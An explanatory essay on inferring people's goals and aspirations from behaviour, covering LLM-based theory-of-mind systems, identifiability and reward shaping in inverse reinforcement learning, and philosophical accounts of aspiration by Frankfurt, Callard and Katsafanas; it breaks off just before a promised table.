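Across five sets of questions of this general type, AutoToM was right 81% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it used. The improvement was largest on a set with very long descriptions, where AutoToM scored 76% and GPT-4o scored 44%. A version whose models of the person were specified by hand did only slightly better than AutoToM, at 83%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results don't show how much the method would help a current one.

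Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes generates hypotheses irrelevant to the question. It also estimates likelihoods poorly when several hypotheses are similar, and sometimes leaves out a relevant mental state. High scores don't necessarily show that it can generate the right goal. For example, the question about Kavya supplies both possible beliefs, so AutoToM only has to choose between them.

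### A robot with four possibilities

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to plan the robot's moves, handle conversation and score the person's possible goals, but not to propose those goals. In the experiment, a person and a robot take turns building a structure from coloured pieces, and they can talk to each other. Each partner has a picture, hidden from the other, of how the structure should look from their own side.

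The robot considers four pictures the person might have. For each one, the language model predicts what the person would do and rates how well that matches what they have done. These two steps replace the planner in P(actions | goal), and Bayes' rule then updates the robot's estimate.

Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. They took an average of 5.2 steps with the full version and 6.4 with one that didn't estimate the person's goal. The third version used a policy trained in advance by reinforcement learning. Only one student finished the task with it, and the other four gave up in frustration. The average trust score was 68.6 before the experiment. Afterward it was 84.9 for the full version, 81.1 for the one that didn't estimate goals and 57.1 for the trained policy.

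The average probability the robot assigned to the correct picture started at 0.25 and rose after each of its two updates. But a difference of about one step among five people is weak evidence that inferring the goal helped, especially since the students could also tell the robot what they wanted. In simulations, two players using language models finished within 15 steps in only six of ten attempts. A language model paired with the trained policy never finished, although two copies of the trained policy always did.

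The four pictures were also fixed in advance. One was never used, so the robot had to rule out a false possibility but never had to come up with the true one.

### More detail without more evidence

A language model can also invent detail about a situation. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, tested whether this helps a robot interpret vague requests. In each of 400 household episodes, a person does several things and then asks the robot for help without making clear what they want. One method reasons from the text, first about the person's goal and then about what the robot should do. The other adds a generated description and picture of every action.

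The two methods showed no statistically significant difference in any of 16 comparisons, which covered four language models, from a small open one to GPT-5, at four levels of difficulty. Inaccurate pictures and descriptions probably weren't the reason, since human checkers found that 94% of those they examined matched the facts of the episode.

The original text already described every relevant object, so the additions contained no new evidence about what the person wanted. At the hardest level, the request is ambiguous even given the person's actions, and the robot needs strong prior knowledge of human preferences to resolve it. A language model can suggest what people usually prefer in such a situation, but this person may prefer something else.

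### Goals the observer has never heard of

More guesses would have helped most people who missed "chump", since they presumably knew the word, but wouldn't help an observer who has no concept of the goal. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, gives the example of watching someone post a letter without knowing that postal services exist. The observer sees the person put some paper in a metal box and walk away, and none of the goals the observer knows about explains this.

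Uchiyama classifies ways of inferring goals by whether the goal is already in the observer's repertoire and whether the observer has to imagine something hidden to explain the action.

| | Goals the observer knows | Goals outside the observer's repertoire |
|---|---|---|
| Without imagining anything hidden | Goal attribution: seeing an action as aimed at a familiar goal | Imitation: treating the action itself as the goal |
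| By imagining something hidden | Theory of mind: explaining the action by, for example, a false belief | Theory of environment: supposing that the world works in some unknown way |

An observer who imitates the person can put paper in the box too, but he won't learn what the action is for. With a "theory of environment", he would take his failure to explain the action as a sign that the box does something he doesn't know about. He could then experiment with the box to find out more. Uchiyama argues that this may be how people discover new things to do, and that inverse reinforcement learning has the same limitation as theory of mind because it searches only among known goals. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiment to support it.

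Ordinary Bayesian inference can hide the failure that should prompt this search, because the best goal on the list can have a high posterior probability even if it explains the actions very badly. To notice that a goal is missing, the observer has to check how probable the actions were under each goal on the list before dividing by P(actions).

A language model could easily suggest posting the letter as a goal, because people have written a great deal about posting letters. It can give an observer many goals that he has never come across. But its proposals favour common aims, much as the participants' guesses favoured "jump" over "chump". If someone asked it why a woman might walk to the library past a pharmacy, it would probably list collecting a prescription ahead of seeing her childhood home. The prescription would explain her route well, so the observer would have no reason to look for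 another goal.

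## What behaviour cannot settle

An observer may consider the right goal and still be unable to identify it, because another goal predicts exactly the same actions. The philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod illustrated this with a surgeon who is both Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. As Jekyll he operates to cure his patients, and as Hyde he makes the same movements because he enjoys his victims' pain. Someone who saw only the surgeon's hands could infer several levels of his plan, for example that he picks up the scalpel in order to cut. But the movements are equally probable whether he wants to heal or to harm, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. An observer who starts with a one-in-a-million probability that the surgeon is a sadist will have the same probability after watching a thousand operations.

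A shortage of data is a different problem, which more observations can solve. In the warehouse, each further trip past item 1 raised the odds that the worker needed it. When the likelihood ratio is 1, further observations leave the odds unchanged. A goal or reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. The surgeon's purpose is not identifiable from his hand movements, but it might be from a record that also shows whether he gives his patients an anaesthetic.

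Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) separate two tasks in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The first is to estimate a person's policy, which an observer can do by counting how often she takes each action in each state. If every state keeps recurring, the observed frequencies converge on the true probabilities. The second is to infer what she wants once her policy is known exactly. Watching her for longer can't help with this, because the observer already predicts her actions as well as anyone could.

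This ambiguity matters a great deal to someone who wants to know a person's goals, though Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it need not matter to someone who only wants a machine to imitate that person.

### A subgoal that looks like a goal

Some ambiguity in a reward function is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, changes the scale's units or zero point but not the person's preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the remaining ambiguity in general terms, as a set of transformations. A type of behaviour determines the reward "up to" that set if two reward functions lead to the same policy exactly when one of the transformations turns the first into the second.

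One transformation is less innocent than a change of units. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell on what researchers call reward shaping. Let Φ, the potential, assign any number at all to each state. Then the reward function

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same optimal policies as R. The added terms cancel along any path. On arriving in s′ the person gains γΦ(s′), and on her next move she pays Φ(s′), which the discount factor shrinks to γΦ(s′). All that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where she started.

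Suppose a woman has locked herself out of her house, and a neighbour has a spare key. There are three states: outside without the key, outside with the key, and inside. Fetching the key takes 3 points of effort, being inside is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. She wants the key only to open the door. Let Φ be 5 when she is outside with the key, and 0 otherwise.

| What she does | Original reward | Shaped reward |
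|---|---|---|
| Waits without the key | 0 | 0 |
| Fetches the key | −3 | −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 |
| Waits with the key | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Gives the key back | 0 | −5 |
| Unlocks the door and goes in | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

With the original rewards, fetching the key and going in is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. With the shaped rewards, it is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is also 6. If she waits for one step before unlocking the door, she loses 1 point under either set of rewards. A Boltzmann-rational person's action probabilities also stay the same, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount.

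In the original column, the woman dislikes fetching the key and does it only to get through the door. In the shaped column, she enjoys fetching the key and values going in half as much as she really does. This makes a subgoal look like something she wants for its own sake, and nothing she does in this small world could show otherwise.

The shaped rewards lead to the same behaviour as the original ones only because they include a penalty for giving the key back. Without it, a woman with the shaped rewards would do best to keep fetching and returning the key forever, which would be worth about 7.9 points. An observer who sees her go indoors can therefore rule out a simple bonus for fetching keys, but not the shaped rewards with the penalty included. He may sensibly prefer the original rewards because they are simpler, but her behaviour is not evidence for them over the shaped ones.

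### Every reward behind a policy

Cao and colleagues worked out the full set of reward functions that could produce a given policy in an entropy-regularised agent, which receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied on top of its ordinary rewards. The parameter λ sets the size of the bonus. Such an agent chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1/λ, where the value of an action takes into account that later choices will be varied too.

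Suppose the observer knows the agent's policy π, the transition probabilities P, the discount factor and λ. He can then pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function produces that policy and makes v(s) the value of being in state s:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The policy doesn't restrict v, which leaves one number per state free. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. If the woman outside her house has two possible actions in each of three states, her reward function has six numbers. The two actions' probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only one independent number per state, which leaves three undetermined. Lowering v by Φ again adds the shaping term to the reward, averaged over the states the action might lead to.

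Choosing a v that is the same in every state is especially bad for finding subgoals, because the reward for an action is then just λ times the logarithm of its probability, plus a constant. Every step the woman usually takes looks rewarding in itself, so we can't distinguish what she does for its own sake from what she does as a means. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume something like a constant v, because they treat the person as not looking ahead.

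A perfect planner's choices show which action is best but not by how much, and a reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any of them. An observer can therefore learn more from a planner who sometimes takes the second-best action, provided the observer knows how the frequency of a mistake depends on the reward lost by making it.

A second policy can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the observer could also see how the locked-out woman behaves when she is very impatient, with a discount factor γ of 0.25. With the original rewards, fetching the key and going in is worth −3 + 0.25 × 10 = −0.5, so she would rather stay outside. With the shaped rewards, it is worth 1.5 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.75, so she would fetch the key. Her behaviour differs because the shaping terms, which cancelled when γ was 0.9, do not cancel at 0.25.

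Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities, their two policies together determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the two settings are "value-distinguishing". This means roughly that only trivial adjustments to v in one setting can be matched by adjustments in the other.

That condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent one that a computer can verify from the transition probabilities. The paper also shows when changing the discount factor is enough by itself. The agent's actions must differ enough in where they lead that the matrix of differences between their transition probabilities has a rank one less than the number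 of states. The locked-out woman's situation has three states, and it passes this test if her actions are to wait or to take the next step towards going in, because the matrix then has rank 2.

In a numerical test, Cao and colleagues used a random world with ten states and five actions, and gave the computer one policy, for a discount factor of 0.95. The search, run from six random starting points, reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not recover the true rewards, even though there was no sampling error. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the search recovered the rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

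The theorem requires more than an observer of real people is likely to have. The observer can't set someone's discount factor, and comparing two people with different amounts of patience may not help, because they may also want different things. The observer also needs accurate estimates of the policies, since small errors in them can produce large errors in the inferred rewards if the two settings are nearly alike.

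Rolland and colleagues add that no number of observed agents would be enough when part of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of what anyone does. A woman may be happier on dry days, but adding 5 points to her reward for every dry day would not alter any of her choices, because she can't bring dry days about.

### Changing the situation

An experimenter can usually change a person's surroundings more easily than her patience. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an experimenter who chooses the environments in which to watch an agent. They distinguish representational unidentifiability, which concerns matters such as the units of reward and never goes away, from experimental unidentifiability, which arises when several reward functions fit the agent's behaviour in the environments observed so far.

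In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. It may want only x, or it may also like another square, y, and pass through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Its policy would be the same in either case. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding as well. A further maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

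If the experimenter can rearrange the world without limit, Amin and Singh show that she needs surprisingly few experiments:

1. She pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. She finds the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, she offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best state and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. She closes in on the point of indifference by halving the range each time, and does this for all the states at once.

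With 128 states, seven experiments would find the best state, seven would find the worst, and ten using gambles would determine every other state's reward to within about 0.001, for a total of 24.

A real experimenter can do much less. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each, and the rest were worth nothing. The best single maze still left an error of more than 5 points. They therefore recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, whatever the agent does in it.

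These results depend on what the rewards can be attached to. If the locked-out woman finds her door open, she walks straight in, because that is worth 10 points and fetching the key first would be worth only 6. An observer who had concluded that fetching the key is worth 1.5 and going in is worth 5 would expect her to visit the neighbour first, for a total of 6 instead of 5. Her choice shows that he was wrong.

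But an observer who applies the shaping formula strictly can still say that she enjoys fetching keys, as long as he adds that going in is worth half as much to her once she has one. Going in from the state without the key has a shaped reward of 10, since Φ is 0 in that state. The result of Ng and colleagues holds in every environment, so no arrangement of doors would refute him while her discount factor stays the same. Amin and Singh avoid the problem by attaching rewards only to states, and Cao and colleagues by attaching them only to states and actions. In practice an observer has to make a similar assumption, for example that being indoors is worth the same to her whatever she is holding, and few people would object to that.

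The same approach works for everyday subgoals. Take the woman who walks to the library past the pharmacy. An observer, or a helper who knows her, could try several changes:

- Someone delivers her medicine. If she now walks straight to the library, she had been going to the pharmacy for the medicine. If she still goes that way, she has another reason or a habit.
- The pharmacy closes for the day. If she looks for another one, she wants what pharmacies sell. If she still walks down the same street, she may want to see her childhood home.
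- The library closes. If she goes to the pharmacy anyway, she was not going there as a step towards visiting the library.

The last change would also help show why the man stops at the market on his way home. If he goes to the market on days when he is already at home, the market is a goal and not just a stop.

Achieving a subgoal for someone does not always show whether they value it for its own sake. If a neighbour brings a locked-out woman her key, she will unlock the door whether or not she enjoys fetching keys. To find out, the observer has to make the key unnecessary, for example by opening the door, and see whether she still fetches it.

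Dr Jekyll, who operates to cure, and Mr Hyde, who operates to harm, would also respond differently if a pill could cure the patient without an operation. Jekyll would prescribe it, while Hyde would look for a reason to operate. Telling the man at Anscombe's pump that the poison has lost its strength is a similar test. But Hyde may also want to avoid prison. He would then prescribe the pill whenever anyone might find out, and an observer could not detect his wish to harm from the behaviour they see.

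### Wanting and planning badly

So far the observer has known how the person turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if he has to infer that as well. They call the link between wants and actions a planner p, which takes a reward function R and produces a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, so any pair of planner and reward function that produces it fits everything he could observe.

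Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function is possible. For any policy and any R, there is a planner that turns R into that policy, if only because a planner may ignore R and produce the same policy every time. Armstrong and Mindermann describe several pairs that always fit:

| What the person wants | How she plans | In the case of the locked-out woman |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: R is 0 everywhere | She follows a fixed policy regardless of R | She goes through the motions of getting indoors |
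| Whatever she does: 1 for the action she takes in each state, 0 for the others | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to fetch the key when she has none, and wants to turn it when she has it |
| The reverse of whatever she does | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates every step and always picks the worst one |
| The reverse of her real wants: −R | Her real way of planning, with the sign of the reward flipped | She longs to stay outside and makes the opposite choice at every point |

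No experiment can distinguish a woman who wants to be inside from one who wants to stay outside but plans backwards, choosing the worst actions for her goal. If the door were opened, both would walk straight in. Armstrong and Mindermann add this to Amin and Singh's two kinds of unidentifiability as a third, which they consider worse. An assistant that knew the woman's policy perfectly but assumed nothing about her planning could not rule out a reward function under which its help would be at least half as harmful as the worst possible help.

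An obvious answer is that these explanations are absurdly contrived, and that an observer should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it down. The argument goes as follows:

1. From any compatible pair, a program can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy.
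2. Starting from the policy, a few extra lines of code are enough to write down any of the first three pairs in the table. They are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. A few lines are also enough to put a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward function. The reversed pair is therefore about as simple as the true one.
4. The true pair contains a great deal of information that the policy doesn't, such as how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. It is therefore probably more complex than the pairs in step 2.

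A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program length. If the true pair needed 20 more bits than a degenerate one, it would start out about a million times less probable. No amount of data could change that ratio, since both pairs predict the same actions.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express the operations briefly, although someone could invent a language in which the true pair was the shortest program of all. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but don't prove. Their evidence is that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person when the question is presented differently. One could reply that "she wants to get in and plans fairly well" may itself be the shortest description of what the woman does. The sensible explanation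 would then be among the simplest too, but it would still only tie with its mirror image, in which she wants to stay out.

A tie like this doesn't matter for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that discusses the paper, compares it to a tie between general relativity and a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data will ever change the relative probability of the two theories, and a physicist could use either. But the choice matters to a person's helper, who should open the door under one theory about the locked-out woman and keep it shut under the other.

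People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which desires and ways of acting count as reasonable. They hope a small set of these assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data.

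### Do modest assumptions help?

Every method described so far already makes such assumptions. The Boltzmann formula with β above 0 makes better actions more likely, which rules out the woman who plans backwards. It also rules out the woman who wants nothing, since with no rewards at stake the formula predicts that she would act at random.

Assuming that people act rationally doesn't rule out the woman who wants each of her actions for its own sake, because her behaviour is perfectly rational given those wants. To exclude her, the observer also needs an assumption about wants, such as that people want a few states of affairs and not thousands of separate movements. An observer who uses a list of candidate goals makes that assumption implicitly. These two fairly uncontroversial assumptions remove all the pairs in the table, so the argument threatens inverse planning in practice less than it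 first appears to.

It is harder to tell whether assumptions that are only roughly right give roughly right answers. A model is misspecified if the truth is not among the possibilities it allows. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give examples of the errors this can cause. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting his password, a model that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that he likes resetting it.

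In their most detailed example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious piece of work, such as writing a paper. The work has a cost of 1, the reward for finishing it is unknown, and each day of delay carries a tiny penalty. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, but Alice leaves it until the last day.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of a person who puts off writing a paper but eventually writes it. One model assumed that she was rational apart from random slips. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally wrote the paper, the model treated all her behaviour as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started.

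The other model allowed for Alice discounting hyperbolically, which means giving special weight to what happens right now. A penalty that is d days away might count for only 1/(1 + d) of its full size. Working today then carries a penalty of 1 point, but the same work tomorrow seems to carry only half a point. She puts it off each day, expecting to do it the next, until another delay would lose her the reward. Under this model, the inferred probability that she didn't care about the paper never became high.

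This is good support for the view that modest assumptions help. The model only had to include the possibility that Alice procrastinates. On the days when she waits, "she doesn't care" and "she cares but procrastinates" predict the same behaviour, so the observer has to consider both. When she works on the last day, the observer can tell them apart, because someone who didn't care would have kept waiting.

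Other results support this, though less strongly. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Chan and colleagues that built several known biases into IRL. It found that errors in the model of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that better models reduced those errors. They also cite Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn people's biases from data and met serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate also report that mistakes about which options a person was choosing between can sometimes be catastrophic. An observer would make a mild version of this mistake by assuming that the woman who crosses the city by taxi had thought of borrowing a bicycle.

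A case from Steinhardt and Evans shows a limit of inferring goals from behaviour. A person spends 99 days on boring tasks to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the tasks lead to it would bring its accuracy below 99%. An observer who judged the models by accuracy would then choose the one that treats the means as the end. The observer would discover the mistake only when a shortcut to the goal appeared and she took it.

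The details of her work might reveal her goal, since someone studying for an exam studies differently from someone reading for fun. Steinhardt and Evans accept this objection as reasonable, but reply that a model with a better account of the underlying structure doesn't always predict better. For example, simple models of word sequences long predicted text better than models based on grammar. Much of the available data also consists of short records of many people that may not include day 100.

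The other case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it both predict what he would do in a wide range of situations, including ones that nobody will ever observe. Alice's behaviour could settle the question once the right assumption was made, but Bob's can't, so the assumption would have to settle it alone. Steinhardt and Evans think people choose between the two theories by drawing on their experience of addiction and their sense of what others value, which is hard to write down as an assumption in a model.

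### Wants, routines and carelessness

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a person's routines are part of her planner. They mention Cundy and Filan's work on options as one of several attempts to allow for a particular bias. A hierarchical model makes the planner more realistic, but it also gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour.

In the simplest case, behaviour doesn't distinguish how much a person wants something from how carefully she chooses. The Boltzmann formula depends only on β multiplied by the value of each action, so someone who wants everything twice as much but has half the β will behave in exactly the same way.

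Routines add a further trade-off. Suppose a woman visits a friend across town and goes via the station on half of her trips, although this is two steps longer than the direct route. To keep the calculation short, we can treat the trip as one choice between two routes, with 1 point deducted per step. The table gives three explanations for her choices and what each predicts if she starts from a place where the detour adds four steps.

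| Explanation | Two-step detour | Four-step detour |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the station is worth 2 points to her, and β is 1 | 50% | 12% |
| She has no interest in the station and doesn't care which route she takes (β is 0) | 50% | 50% |
| She has no interest in the station, but on 43% of trips she follows her routine without considering the direct route; otherwise β is 1 | 50% | 44% |

A change of starting place may not separate the explanations as changing the walls did in the maze, because the observer doesn't know β in advance. Suppose she goes past the station on 44% of the trips with the longer detour. Her routine predicts this rate, but he would see the same rate if she had no routine, the station were worth 2 points to her, and β were about 0.12. So he can't tell whether she likes the station or merely has a habit of going there.

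A third starting place would help if the routine were equally strong there. With a ten-step detour, the routine would still take her past the station on about 43% of trips, while a careless woman who liked the station would go that way on about 28%. But people may drop a routine when it becomes too inconvenient, and a ten-step detour might be long enough for her to notice. If the observer lets the strength of the routine depend on the length of the detour, each new starting place adds an unknown along with an observation.

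The right kind of help depends on which explanation is true. If she takes the detour only out of routine, a helper could save her time by pointing out the direct route. If she likes passing the station, a helper who planned her journeys to avoid the detour would take away something she enjoys.

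## What an aspiration is, and what it is not

The woman's route at least shows that she keeps going past the station, whether she likes it or only goes there out of habit. Some aims have much less effect on what people do. A man may want to be a more patient father but keep shouting at his children, or want to play the piano every evening but keep watching television instead.

An aspiration is an aim that a person endorses for their own future conduct or character but that does not yet govern, or barely governs, what they do. Endorsing an aim involves seeing a failure to meet it as a reason to change, not just liking the idea of it. A father who wants to be patient, for example, thinks he has fallen short when he shouts, and he sees that as a reason to change. Once patience regularly governs how he treats his children, he no longer aspires to it. The word "barely" leaves the boundary vague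 because many people start on an aspiration, sometimes more than once, before it has much effect on their lives.

### Wishes, intentions, goals and values

Wishing requires less than aspiring. People can wish for things they could never bring about, such as being ten years younger, or for things they could get but wouldn't make any effort to get.

Intending usually takes more than aspiring, because it involves having decided. A man who intends to run on Saturday morning turns down a breakfast invitation and looks for his shoes on Friday night, so his intention affects what he does before he runs. Someone who aspires to run may have no particular day in mind. Intentions can also be about trivial things, such as buying milk, that have nothing to do with the kind of person someone wants to be.

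An aspiration is a goal that has little effect on what a person does, however soon they could achieve it. A man who wants to stop interrupting his colleagues could do it at tomorrow's meeting, but if he has wanted this for years and still interrupts everyone, it is an aspiration. A woman two years into an evening law degree may need another four to qualify, but her goal is not an aspiration, because it already determines how she spends most evenings.

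Values are different again. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) adopts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, in which valuing something has four parts: believing that it is good, being emotionally sensitive to it, seeing it as a source of reasons to act, and feeling that these responses are warranted. Callard's mother values opera, so it would make sense for her to make an expensive trip to the opera at Bayreuth. Callard only believes that opera is valuable, so people who know her would be mystified if she went.

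A value can lead to an aspiration. Someone who values early childhood education may decide she ought to volunteer at a nursery more often. This is an aspiration until she does it, though she may have held the value behind it for most of her life.

### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another concept closely related to aspiration, the second-order desire, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to crave cigarettes, while a first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette.

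Frankfurt separates wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. If he did, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a second-order volition that closely resembles an aspiration. He craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does, but he keeps acting on the craving. The willing addict is glad to act on his craving. He has a second-order volition but no aspiration, because he already acts as he wants to.

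People can also have aspirations without wanting to change their desires. A nurse who works nights may aspire to spend more time with her children. She already wants very much to be with them, but she lacks free evenings.

### Working towards a new value

The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word "aspiration" more strictly in her book *Aspiration: The Agency of Becoming* (2018). In her sense, an aspirant works to acquire a new value while only partly understanding what is good about it (Katsafanas, 2019, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*).

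Callard was once an aspirant of this kind. She recalls that when she began a doctorate in classics in her early twenties, she could only have said something vague about wanting "a fulfilling life". She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She had set herself the task of coming to like classics, rather than trying it out as someone might try a new flavour of ice cream.

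Callard contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. While visiting relatives in Hungary, she decided to give up vegetarianism because she thought a good guest should eat what she is offered and enjoy it. She already valued hospitality, so she knew what the change would achieve. Taking up jogging to have more energy is self-cultivation for the same reason. According to *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024), Callard also doesn't count going to medical school for a stable career as aspiration, even if the student ends up with new values.

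It isn't obvious how aspiring in this sense can be rational. Suppose a woman loses 3 points in money and effort by going to a concert, and would get 1 point of enjoyment from it now but 6 if she loved music. Her net reward for going is −2 under her present reward function and 3 under the one she would have as a music lover. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that a person faces this kind of problem when making a decision that will change her core preferences, such as whether to have a child or emigrate. Any answer arbitrarily favours either the person she is or the person she would become.

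The woman could attend the first few concerts for the sake of later enjoyment. But if she only wants enjoyment, which she already values, she is cultivating herself, not aspiring in Callard's sense. L. A. Paul suggests that such a choice could be rational for someone who simply wants new preferences, which is a second-order desire. Callard objects that this desire would give someone the same reason to have a child as to emigrate, so it doesn't explain why they would choose one over the other.

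Callard argues that aspirants act on "proleptic" reasons, which anticipate a value the aspirant doesn't yet fully grasp. Her main example is a student in a music class. Katsafanas calls this student Jane and contrasts her with Brad, who only wants a good grade. Jane wants one too, but she would turn down a way of getting it that didn't help her appreciate music. She doesn't appreciate music much yet, so she may have to promise herself chocolate for listening to a little more of a symphony.

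Jane would overstate her love of music if she said that she listens because it is valuable, and she would be giving Brad's reason if she said that she listens for the grade. Callard thinks that these considerations combine into a single reason with two "faces". The proximate face is what appeals to Jane now, such as the grade, and the distal face is the value that music would have for the person she is trying to become.

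Callard's aspirant is therefore already acting on her aim. A person with an aspiration in the broader sense may not have acted yet, and she may fully understand why achieving it would be good.

### Do aspirants need a special kind of reason?

Katsafanas agrees that people try to acquire new values but doubts that proleptic reasons are needed to explain this. He used to hate running and wanted to stop at every moment of a run. But he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, and he set out to enjoy the running itself. It gradually became easier, and he noticed new things to like about it, such as feeling in control of his fatigue. At every stage he had enough ordinary reasons to run, although the reasons changed.

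Callard argues that a weak desire for music can explain why someone listens to music but not why she works to make the desire stronger. Katsafanas agrees that the desire can't explain this work by itself, but replies that people rarely act on one desire at a time.

He also thinks that ordinary reasons can combine in the way Jane's do. A skilled athlete wants opponents who might beat him, but he also wants to win. If he only wanted difficulty, he could tie his shoelaces together, and if he only wanted to win, he could play against children. The two wants combine into a want for tough but beatable opponents. Nobody thinks this requires a new kind of reason.

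Katsafanas doesn't see a problem in Jane being unable to say what is good about music, either. On Anscombe's account of intention, a person needs only a rudimentary idea of what she is doing and why. Jane can say that music seems valuable and that she is trying to find out why. She could also say that people she respects love music and that she wants to understand what they hear in it.

Callard had considered a similar objection two years earlier. An opponent might say that a student like Jane already appreciates music a little, and that this explains her progress just as valuing hospitality explained Callard's decision to eat meat. Callard replies that the student's appreciation supports her only as the "spongy mud of a swamp" supports someone standing in it. She admits that this is a metaphor and that her opponent can fairly ask for more, so she turns to the example of college education,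 which is harder to explain away.

Callard concludes that college students must be changing themselves in a way that is unlike both a young child's education and a well-informed shopper's purchase. A young child's teachers know what is good for the child and bring about the change. Callard finds it disrespectful to treat adults this way, because they should be in charge of their own education. Well-informed shoppers know what they want and check that they got it, but students go to college partly to learn what is worth wanting.

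This is a good reply to someone who thinks that people either serve values they already have or undergo changes that are not their own doing. It is less effective against Katsafanas, who accepts that people aim at new values and denies only that they need a special kind of reason for it. The ordinary reasons he appeals to seem enough to explain the runner's case, and probably Jane's.

Wolfson makes a different complaint, that Callard's aspirants never seem to want what they are working towards. The music student respects music but takes no pleasure in it, so it is unclear why she started. Wolfson thinks that people usually have some acquaintance with what they are pursuing, and that this motivates them. Katsafanas's story fits Wolfson's view well, since he enjoyed parts of running long before he enjoyed running itself.

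### Strivings and desired behaviour

Psychologists and computer scientists use related concepts that depend less on what a person understands about a value. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Robert Emmons's concept of a striving, a recurring personal pursuit that organises many activities and outlasts any single project. For example, someone living abroad might watch music from their home country, follow its elections and look into health monitoring for relatives. Each activity has its own purpose, but all three may belong to a striving to stay connected to family and culture.

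A striving is near the top of a person's means-end hierarchy and has many activities below it. An aspiration may also be near the top, but it has few or no activities below it. A goal counts as a striving only if the person keeps returning to it, whether or not they achieve it.

Chen and colleagues instead start from what the user tells a behaviour support agent. They compare the user's actual behaviour with the user's "desired behaviour", which is how the user wants to behave according to their own understanding. If the two don't match, the user may need more or different help, or their goals may have changed since they last told the agent about them.

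Unlike a striving, desired behaviour can therefore include things the user has never done. It also depends on the user accurately describing what they want.

### Five people

The table applies the four concepts to five people. The "stricter sense" is Callard's, and the last column assumes each person is talking to a support agent.

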